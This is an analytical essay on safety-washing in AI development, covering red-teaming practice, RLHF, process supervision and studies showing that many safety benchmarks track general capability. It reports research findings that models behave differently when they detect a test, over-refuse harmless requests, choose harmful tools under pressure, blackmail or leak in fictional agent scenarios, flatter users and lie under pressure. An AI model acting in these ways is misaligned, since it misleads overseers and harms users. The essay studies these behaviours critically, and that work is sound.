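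Schneier's defence of reassurance depends on knowing that the real risk is low. He could calculate the risk of abduction from two decades of records, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so a company that calms the public about them cannot show that it is correcting an exaggerated fear. Schneier on Security's *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* also reports an objection from an audience member at one of his talks, that people who have been reassured will underestimate the danger if the threat grows. This is a particular concern with AI because a safeguard that reassured people about last year's model may be much less adequate for a more capable one.

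### Is red-teaming theater?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Testers of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, try to make a model misbehave, for example by persuading it to explain how to build a weapon. Developers often mention this testing when they release a model.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined recent industry cases and surveyed the research literature. They found that red-teaming exercises varied in their purpose, which was often vague, and in their targets, testers, resources and effect on later decisions. Gradient Flow's summary of the study, *A Critical Look at Red-Teaming Practices in Generative AI*, adds that there were no reporting standards and that results depended heavily on the testers' skill and budget. If a company says only that it "red-teamed" its model, readers cannot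 tell whether a few contractors tested it for an afternoon or specialists tested it for months.

Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater. They did not conclude that red-teaming is useless, and they thought companies might be using it effectively in private. They offered a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and fixing the weakness can make the model safer, but a failed attack proves much less. Suppose testers try 1,000 harmful requests, get 20 dangerous answers and fix all 20. The model has improved, but attackers with more time may find a phrasing that nobody tried. The testers can therefore support the claim that they found and fixed 20 weaknesses far better than the claim that the model is safe because they red-teamed it.

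*Security practices in AI development* (2025) is harsher, arguing that because companies choose which threats to test for, they can adjust red-teaming to their own preferences. Whenever people worry about AI, companies can then acknowledge the concern and cite red-teaming as something they are already doing about it. Companies could abuse this, but doctors and engineers also answer concerns by describing their precautions. To show that an exercise was theater, a critic would need evidence that it was too weak to support the claims made about it, or that the company ignored the results.

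*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's own red team, acknowledges healthy scepticism about current practice. It responds with case studies and eight lessons, and says red-teaming should imitate real attacks on whole products, not just on models. The paper is useful evidence that red-teaming can be substantial, although it comes from the people who do the work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that most efforts still concentrate on technical flaws in models. The Hugging Face breach shows why that is a problem, since testing a chatbot's answers would not have revealed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

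The field has not settled what red-teaming should achieve. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that questions remained about how to do it and what it can do for safety after two years of large public exercises at the hacker conference DEF CON. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, cites earlier research that recommends setting clear goals, basing them on realistic threats and deciding in advance how to report and fix what testers find. If a company has done this, outsiders can ask whether it fixed the weaknesses or delayed the release.

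### Emissions have a meter

The commenter on Vaintrob's post was right that outsiders can check emissions more easily than AI safety. This is the main difference between greenwashing and safety-washing. Anyone with the right equipment can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic AI risk. Delmas and Burbano could treat a firm's environmental performance as a given and study how the firm communicated about it. An AI developer may not know whether its own safety performance is good or bad.

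Measurement does not prevent cheating. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers helped expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, but there is no equivalent of a road test for catastrophic risk.

A record free of catastrophes does not settle the question either. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 percent a year, a decade would still pass without one about 90 percent of the time. If the chance were a hundred times smaller, the figure would be 99.9 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of which risk is the true one, although most people would regard the two very differently.

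The gap is smaller for everyday harms. Researchers can count false medical answers and test how often a model helps with a simulated fraud, though they may still disagree about which tests are realistic. Environmental claims can also be hard to measure. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission charged the retailer Kmart over disposable plates labelled "biodegradable". The plates may have decomposed in compost, but most such waste goes to landfills, incinerators or recycling facilities, where it would not break down within a reasonably short time.

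The EU directive's rule on future claims may be the most useful precedent for AI. Nobody can yet measure a company's emissions in 2040, so a company that makes a promise about them must have a plan with dated milestones and let an independent party verify it. Legislators could require the same of a developer that promises to install protections before its models reach a danger threshold. But while inspectors can measure whether emissions have fallen by each milestone, they might be unable to tell how much the risk of catastrophe had fallen, even if an AI developer completed every test and installed every safeguard in its plan on time.

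## Capability and product work presented as safety

The company in Scholl's post planned to train transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to use every API in the world. An API lets one program give instructions to another. Scholl did not name the company, but its launch text identifies it as Adept, a start-up led by David Luan that launched on 26 April 2022. *I called it. Adept intends to make it so* (2022), a blog post from the following day, quotes Adept's announcement, which described its product plan as "the most practical and safest path to general intelligence".

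Scholl understood the company to have two reasons: building the product would involve collecting feedback about people's preferences, and people often wish AI systems could act in the physical world more easily, which being able to use all the APIs would help them do. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, although he knew the company only from its website.

He reported what Adept's announcement said about learning people's preferences but left out another of its reasons. Adept also said that its models would be much narrower than giant models that generate language or make decisions on their own. They would only be an interface to existing software, which would make problems with bias easier to reduce.

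Narrow tools are often safer, but Adept did not plan to limit itself to them. In September 2022, Adept's *ACT-1* introduced the company's first large model and described general intelligence as a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer. Such a system could send emails, move money and delete files. Adept's launch press release had presented the ability to act as an advantage over OpenAI's GPT-3, which could only read and write. That ability may be a commercial advantage, but it also gives the system more ways to cause harm. Even if Adept was right that its models would be less biased, that would not make them a safer route to general intelligence.

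Adept's argument from feedback depends on what users correct. In one of its examples, a user asks the model to draw stairs between two points in a blueprint. Correcting the drawing teaches the model what that user wanted and makes it better at drawing stairs, but does not teach it to refuse a request to empty another person's bank account. For feedback to make Adept's approach the safest path, it would have to teach the model limits as well as skills, and those limits would have to hold as the model became far more capable. Adept also needed to show that its approach was safer than the alternatives. Using feedback did not set it apart, because OpenAI had published a method for training language models on human feedback the month before.

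Import AI (2022), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, reported that Adept had raised $65 million and treated it as a bet on making large models useful. One of Scholl's readers found it hard to imagine a smart person believing the safety argument, but thought the claim could still help associate the company with AI safety, since few people have time to criticise the plans of smaller AI companies.

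By September, Adept was calling its approach "a practical path". It acknowledged that its systems could cause harm if they were misused or misaligned with users' preferences, and promised a careful, staged release. The original wording was an overstated safety claim. Whether it was safety-washing depends on what Adept's founders had checked before making it, which is not public.

### Training on human feedback

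Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is much harder to judge than the case of Adept, a small company with a weak argument. Safety researchers had thought through their reasons for developing RLHF, but it also helped turn language models into popular products.

The method has three steps. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

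In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computation needed for GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

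Some of the gains were clearly safety gains, at least in the sense of reducing everyday harm. On tasks that required working only from a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. But it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it tended to follow harmful instructions, and warned that models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse.

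"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" is also open about whose wishes the model had learned. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The prompts came from customers, so the training reflected what customers valued, and the paper notes that a customer might want people to spend more time on its platform than those people would like. OpenAI has elsewhere described alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, which is a much broader goal than satisfying the people who buy access to a model.

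Ren and colleagues discuss an objection to this kind of work, which they call "business alignment". The objection is that researchers reduce human values to preferences, and then to preferences about business tasks such as summarising and copy-editing. They distrust such intuitive arguments, whether for or against alignment research, and think measurement should settle the matter. They found that scores on common tests of human preference, among other benchmarks, rise with general capability.

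### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he published *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a response to critics who thought the research had done more harm than good. Christiano (2023) argued that researchers usually have to build basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems, and that they learn more about how human feedback will fail by building and studying a system than by speculating. He added that the same ingredients are needed for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge evaluate their answers.

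Christiano's critics mainly argued that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially, that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF before long anyway. He made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

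One commenter could not understand how Christiano could think this so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter attributed most of that success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant, that anyone could easily try it, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on good example dialogues instead would have had a very similar effect.

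The InstructGPT results give the critics some support. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on written demonstrations in about 73 percent of comparisons, so training on demonstrations alone was clearly worse for these prompts. But a win rate counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so it doesn't show how many customers OpenAI would have lost without the extra training. Commenters also compared two later OpenAI models, only one of which had gone through full RLHF, but those models may have differed in other ways.

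The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. Later in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Someone who replied accepted this as plausible and guessed that the money might bring general AI forward by a week or two. The commenter thought it would do more harm than ordinary investment because more of it would go directly towards building general AI. These figures are all estimates, and the disagreement was mostly about how much one successful product changes an industry's course.

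Another commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers did less harm by developing it, but also less good. The response was that developing a method earlier still matters, so the benefits of having it sooner must be weighed against the harms. The same reasoning applies to any defence of capability work as inevitable. A company cannot claim the full safety benefit of its work while dismissing the acceleration because a competitor would have caused it.

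Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad to people, and some bad behaviour looks fine. Christiano answered that researchers can train models without RLHF and study those. That works for researchers, but customers see only the RLHF-trained model and may conclude that the underlying problem is gone.

Christiano wrote that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work, and that researchers should justify it by arguing that it helps address important failures. The original research was a reasonable bet by that standard, and Ouyang and colleagues described its limits honestly. A company does not meet the standard by simply citing its use of human feedback as proof that a product is safe.

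### Rewarding each step

In 2023 OpenAI researchers made a stronger claim about alignment and performance. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation and another in the fifth that happens to cancel it. Outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer, would treat the solution as correct. Process supervision checks every step and would mark the third line as wrong.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared process supervision with outcome supervision. A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each mathematics problem, and a reward model picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. The process-supervised reward model, trained on about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive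 retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8 percent. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, process supervision scored 72.9 percent and outcome supervision 63.8 percent.

The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of supervision differed. Process supervision again performed better, which makes the mathematics result fairly solid.

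An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. They argued that it was safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed and is more likely to produce reasoning that people can follow, while outcome supervision might teach a model to get good results by means that nobody wanted.

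These are sensible arguments, but the experiments did not test them. The researchers measured how many final answers were correct, but not whether people could follow the reasoning more easily or whether a model was less likely to cheat. They also trained only the model that chose between solutions, not the one that wrote them, so no model in the study learned to reason in a way that people had endorsed. The study shows that a method with a plausible safety benefit improved mathematical performance. To show a negative alignment tax, the researchers would have needed to measure the safety benefit too.

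Earlier research offers some direct support. Lightman and colleagues cite a 2022 study of primary-school mathematics, which found that the two methods gave similar final accuracy but that process supervision produced fewer correct answers through faulty reasoning. That matters for safety if people rely on a model's reasoning to check its conclusions. Lightman and colleagues said nobody knew how far their results would extend beyond mathematics.

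Other researchers have often used the method to improve performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* includes it in a survey of such improvements. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that generated the step-by-step labels without human labellers. Automatic labels weaken the original safety argument, which relied on people endorsing each step. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites the result in support of a system that checks arithmetic and sources when answering financial questions. These few examples cannot show how the whole field uses the method, and its inventors are not responsible for what others do with it.

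### General arguments for the safety label

Companies and researchers also defend capability work as safety work with arguments that don't depend on a particular method. Each argument can be right under some conditions, so it helps to identify those conditions.

**Useful models need alignment.** InstructGPT supports this argument, since customers wanted a model that did what they asked. Ouyang and colleagues add that developers may not adopt alignment methods that make their models worse, so a method that customers like has an advantage. But product work counts as safety work only if what makes the product sell also reduces the harm in question. This is often true of work to reduce invented facts, because customers dislike them. Giving customers what they want doesn't reduce harm when they are trying to cause it, or when a chatbot keeps their attention by flattering them. And where customers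 already demand an improvement, companies have a commercial reason to make it, so outsiders learn little about a company's priorities when it calls the improvement a safety measure.

One safety argument for training frontier models is that some problems may appear only in very capable systems. Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers could study systems much closer to being dangerous, and Ouyang and colleagues thought that working on current models forced them to keep pace with the rest of the field. But these are mainly reasons to give safety researchers access to the best existing models. InstructGPT's researchers started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had already trained. Lightman and colleagues found the benefits of process supervision even in models trained with about 200 times less computation than GPT-4, although they used a large model to supervise the small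 ones. To justify training a more powerful model for safety research, a company would have to name a problem that existing models cannot reveal and give its researchers enough time and computing power to study it. It would also have to expect the value of what they learn to outweigh the danger of building the model, including the risk that competitors will respond with more powerful models of their own.

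**Reliability is safety.** This holds when people use a system for good purposes and the main danger is a mistake. A model that calculates drug doses correctly is safer for patients than one that gets them wrong. Lightman and colleagues make a similar point about long chains of reasoning, which a single error can ruin. But a criminal also benefits from a model that makes fewer mistakes. Improved reliability makes a system safer overall only if the harm it prevents outweighs the extra misuse it enables. Reliability also doesn't help if a model has the wrong goal, since the model will pursue that goal more effectively.

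One argument for capability work is that if someone is going to build very powerful AI, it is better for a careful company to get there first. This can justify almost any capability work at a company that considers itself careful. But the argument holds only if the company is actually safer than its rivals and stays that way under commercial pressure. The company must also be willing to use its lead, for example by delaying a release to fix a problem, even if that means losing the lead. And its own progress must not speed up its competitors so much that everyone has less time to make AI safe. The commenter who argued with Christiano thought ChatGPT had sped up competitors in this way by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

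Outsiders can check some of these conditions. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop is relevant because the argument depends on a leader that will slow down when it needs to. The sacrifices Amodei listed in the company's defence, such as the delay to its Mythos model, are relevant for the same reason. The effect on competitors is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what they would have done if the company had held back.

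Replying to a reader of his post, Scholl wrote that when a company's leaders talk about safety, people often wrongly conclude that its capability work will somehow help with safety, even if the company spends only a small part of its resources on safety. None of the four arguments supports that conclusion, because they all depend on what the company does with its models, its researchers' time and its lead.

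### Counting safety papers

One could check a company's priorities by measuring how much of its published research concerns safety, but the two OpenAI papers show how difficult it is to classify that research. Going by the researchers' stated aims would probably put both under alignment, while going by what the experiments measured would put *Let's Verify Step by Step* under mathematical reasoning and might split InstructGPT between alignment and capabilities. If a company has published 100 papers, 10 of them presented as safety research, and 4 of those 10 mainly improve general performance, its safety share is either 10 percent or 6 percent, depending on whether those 4 count.

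The share can also change for reasons unrelated to how much safety work a company does. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers in one year. The next year it keeps most of its capability research secret from competitors and publishes 20 of each. Its safety share has risen from 20 to 50 percent, although it has done no more safety work. The share can also fall if a company keeps research on its safeguards private so that attackers cannot study it.

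Paper counts are still useful for finding gaps. If a company says it is worried about biological weapons but has never published anything on the subject, outsiders have good reason to ask what it is doing about them. But a count gives a small experiment the same weight as a two-year project. It also cannot show whether anyone at the company used the results, so a paper about a filter the company never installed counts as much as one about a filter that protects every user.

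## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Classifying papers by subject cannot show whether the research made models safer than they would have become anyway. To investigate this, Ren and colleagues collected benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety and checked whether these ranked models in much the same order as ordinary tests of ability. Around half did. A company can improve its results on such a benchmark just by training a larger model, and then present the improvement as progress on safety.

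The study covers open-weight language models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are much weaker than the models companies sell now.

### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, separately from 26 chat models, which developers have further trained to follow instructions and hold conversations.

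Next they normalised each column, rescaling the scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, a test with scores from 5 to 90 would count for more than one with scores from 60 to 80.

They then reduced each row to a single number with principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. It gives each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the models' weighted totals are as spread out as possible. These weights make up the first principal component, and the total is the model's capabilities score:

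capabilities score = (weight 1 × normalised score 1) + … + (weight 12 × normalised score 12)

This total is a reasonable measure of overall ability because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. It accounted for 78.3 percent of the variation in test results among the base models and 70.8 percent among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest chat models, scored 4.85, while a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

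Finally, they calculated each safety benchmark's capabilities correlation, which is the Spearman correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on that benchmark. They first adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models. If there are *n* models and no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

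correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose a safety benchmark ranks five models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that the top two are swapped. Those two models each have a *d* of 1, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. Identical orders would give 100 percent, and completely reversed orders −100 percent.

Ren and colleagues also compared the safety scores with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. They had estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. The results were mostly similar, which makes it less likely that the correlations depend on their choice of capability tests.

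To decide what counts as a high correlation, they measured how closely capability benchmarks correlate with one another, which averaged 67.5 percent for chat models. They also cite the 81.5 percent correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that are meant to measure the same thing. A safety benchmark that correlates this closely with capabilities is hard to tell apart from another capability test. They treated anything below 40 percent as low.

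### High, low and negative correlations

This selection of the results for chat models shows how widely the benchmarks differed:

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer popular misconceptions chosen as answers | 81.2% | 83.1% |
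| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | More correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Smaller differences in how the model treats demographic groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to human-written prompts that try to defeat a model's refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of whatever answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
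| WMDP biosecurity | Less knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% | −91.1% |

A high positive correlation means that more capable models usually get better safety scores. A developer could have expected a larger model to do better on TruthfulQA even if nobody at the company had worked on truthfulness. When the correlation is low, as it is for Discrim-Eval, general ability is a poor predictor of which models do well, so a better score probably has some other cause.

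A negative correlation means that more capable models usually do worse. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, so developers had reason to expect that scaling up their models would produce more flattery. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and counts correct answers against the model. Because more capable models know more about biology, including its dangerous parts, this scoring makes a strongly negative correlation almost inevitable. A company could not improve its WMDP score by training a larger model, though it could do so by releasing a weaker one.

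The 40 percent cutoff can be confusing when a correlation is negative. MACHIAVELLI is a set of text-based games that tests whether models seek power or cause harm. Ren and colleagues describe its correlation with general capability as low, although it was −49.9 percent, a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to score worse. "Low" here means only that a company could not use the benchmark to pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

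Benchmarks on the same subject often gave quite different results. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is moral, and more capable models did better on it. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference between knowledge and propensity may explain these results, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measurement.

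Bias tests also differed in how they correlated with capabilities. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous version, the passage does not contain the answer, so a model that picks someone may be relying on a stereotype. The other version, which serves as a comparison, supplies the answer and is mostly a reading test. The capabilities correlation was −37.3 percent for the ambiguous version and 76.8 percent for the other. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results from the second version as a safety metric for its Gemma models. This is an example of an overstated safety claim, although it does not show whether Google DeepMind knew about the problem.

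Capabilities correlations also varied among tests of robustness against attack. AdvGLUE takes the language test GLUE and adds typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to confuse a model. Its capabilities correlation was 65.5 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for the underlying GLUE questions, so the changes had not turned a capability test into a separate test of robustness. Jailbreak tests, which try to bypass a model's refusals, had negative correlations.

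### A calibration example

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 70 percent confidence to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be correct. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to check a model's work.

The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues show that it is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. For a model that always states the same confidence and whose answers are either right or wrong, the formula is:

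Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first part is the calibration term. The refinement term depends only on accuracy and, once accuracy exceeds 50%, shrinks as accuracy increases.

Suppose model A is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, while model B is 85 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
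|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| **Model B** | 95% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.0475 | 0.0575 |

Model B has a much better Brier score than Model A, although its calibration is worse. If a company replaced A with B and announced that calibration had improved, the score would appear to support the claim, even though it improved only because B is more accurate.

Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real models. Across language models, accuracy and performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent. They recommend using root mean square calibration error instead, which is the square root of the calibration term alone. In the example, it would be 0 for A and 10 percentage points for B. Its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1 percent. For image classifiers, the correlations with accuracy were 98.5 percent for the Brier score and 15.2 percent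 for root mean square calibration error.

The Brier score still works for comparing calibration methods on a single model. If a team raised B's confidence to 95 percent without changing its answers, its score would fall from 0.0575 to 0.0475, entirely because of better calibration. The Brier score is misleading when people use it to compare the calibration of models with different accuracy.

A's better calibration does not make it the safer model. A doctor might well prefer B, which is usually right and slightly underconfident, to A, which is well calibrated but wrong 40 percent of the time. The objection is only to describing B's advantage as better calibration.

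### The bitter lesson for safety research

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that AI methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to overtake clever methods designed for a fixed amount of it. Ren and colleagues apply this to safety. They argue that if a problem shrinks as models become more capable, researchers should leave it to normal AI development and work on problems that will remain or get worse. By this reasoning, researchers should put more effort into resistance to jailbreaks than into TruthfulQA.

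This is a sensible way to divide up scarce researchers. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make models more accurate, while they may have less reason to reduce flattery that customers enjoy. But the argument has several weaknesses.

Safety work can be useful even on a problem that larger models would eventually reduce, because it can reduce the problem sooner. Suppose larger models would halve the number of dangerous medical answers in two years, and a safety team could do it now. Patients would benefit for those two years. The team might still do more good elsewhere, depending on how serious the harm is and how soon the larger models arrive.

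Trends can also change direction. TruthfulQA scores at first got worse as models grew, because larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often, and only later began to improve (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). Someone applying the bitter lesson to the early models would have concluded that the problem would get worse with scale. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking correlations as models and training methods change.

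A correlation between a safety score and capability does not explain why the score improves. The chat models in the study had all gone through some further training, and companies with the resources to build the strongest models may also do more safety work. The correlation therefore cannot show that a problem would disappear if everyone stopped working on it.

Successful safety research can raise the correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability. Ren and colleagues say that researchers should judge a new technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. If someone invented a defence against jailbreaks that worked better in larger models, and every developer adopted it, resistance to jailbreaks would rise with capability and researchers could move on to other problems. The high correlation would then be a sign of success, and it would be unfair to call the work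 that produced it safety-washing.

### What the correlation leaves out

A rank correlation ignores how much the scores differ. Suppose five models score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 on a safety benchmark, in exact order of capability. The correlation is 100 percent, but a company could hardly advertise a gain of a few tenths of a point, and a safety technique that added five points would stand out. If the scores were 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the correlation would still be 100 percent, but the same five points could easily go unnoticed among the gains from larger models.

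A reader raised this objection in an online discussion of the paper. The paper mentions the slope of the line relating safety scores to capability in one figure, but its analysis concentrates on correlations. The reader thought it would be clearer to report how much scores varied between models, or to use the slope alone, since a benchmark is useful for safety-washing only if its score rises a lot with capability. One of the authors replied that they had used correlations as a standard measure across benchmarks and had not thought closely about whether slopes would be better. The author agreed that when scores vary little, targeted safety work will usually produce a disproportionately large improvement, and said the paper should probably have explained this.

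With only 26 models, each correlation is also a rough estimate. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about −6 to 64 percent for Discrim-Eval, which includes values well above the cutoff for a low correlation. The range for ETHICS is about 64 to 92 percent, so that result is much more certain. Both ranges should be wider, because several models came from the same companies and so were not independent.

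Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show that a small sample of models can give misleading correlations. They compared tests of AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model decides whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe, and AgentHarm, in which the model itself receives harmful tasks. With seven models, they found a correlation of −64 percent between recognising harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks, which suggested a trade-off between the two. With 18 models, the correlation was 2 percent. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50 percent, positive or negative.

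A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability also depends on the metric. On R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 16 percent with its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records, the correlation rose to 71 percent. A worse problem with R-Judge's official metric, F1, is that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models, without distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones.

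Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Random scores would have a correlation near zero with capability, but they would not measure safety. The correlation can therefore help rule out some claims of safety progress, but accepting a claim requires other evidence. It also describes a benchmark across many models, so it cannot determine whether a particular technique made one model safer.

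### Newer models, agents and lying

Several later studies address similar questions about newer models, but none repeats Ren and colleagues' procedure exactly. The closest is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Its main analysis used 48 of the benchmarks, excluding those with unreliable or nearly identical scores. The study grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure and compared the model rankings within and between groups.

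Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for privacy, ethics, bias and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others in their own group. If privacy benchmarks measured privacy, they should agree with one another more than with tests of reasoning or knowledge. The relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse. The findings held in separate analyses of 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it. This is good evidence that the general problem persisted beyond the models in the original study, although it does not update that study's individual percentages.

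Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In their example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for recent commercial models.

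Other safety benchmarks measured something distinct from general capability. Refusal tests reward a model for turning down harmful requests, while over-refusal tests penalise it for turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so general capability could not explain both scores. A developer that reports only how often its model refuses harmful requests may be hiding that it also refuses too many harmless ones.

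Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Some disagreement may be reasonable, because a label like "bias" covers many different things. But a test's format predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject did. Benchmarks in which another AI model graded free-form answers resembled one another even when their subjects differed. A safety benchmark might therefore have a low correlation with multiple-choice capability tests partly because of how researchers score it.

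Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA scores into a measure of knowledge and compared it with how models behaved as agents. More knowledgeable models tended to do better on simulated retail tasks, with a correlation of 60 percent. But across 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44 percent. When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation was −16 percent, though the uncertainty ranges are too wide to tell whether the relationship had weakened. The results suggest that more competent agents are not reliably safer.

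*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents by giving them a safe tool and a harmful tool that could both complete a task. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the agent faced pressure such as a deadline or a lack of resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose harmful tools 79 percent of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini chose them 15.8 percent of the time when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3 percent when it had an innocent one, although the warnings about its consequences were the same. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its tendency to choose the harmful tool.

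Tests of deception apply the original paper's recommendations most directly. MASK, a benchmark that shares several authors with that paper, is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate if its beliefs are true and honest if it says what it believes. MASK first gives a model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. It then uses neutral questions about the same fact to find out what the model treats as true. If the pressured statement contradicts the neutral answers, the model has lied. A model that sincerely gives the wrong answer both times is inaccurate but has not lied.

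Across 27 models tested on MASK, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty. Larger models tended to be more accurate but lied more often under pressure. A company could use TruthfulQA to present a larger model as more honest, but it could not use MASK that way.

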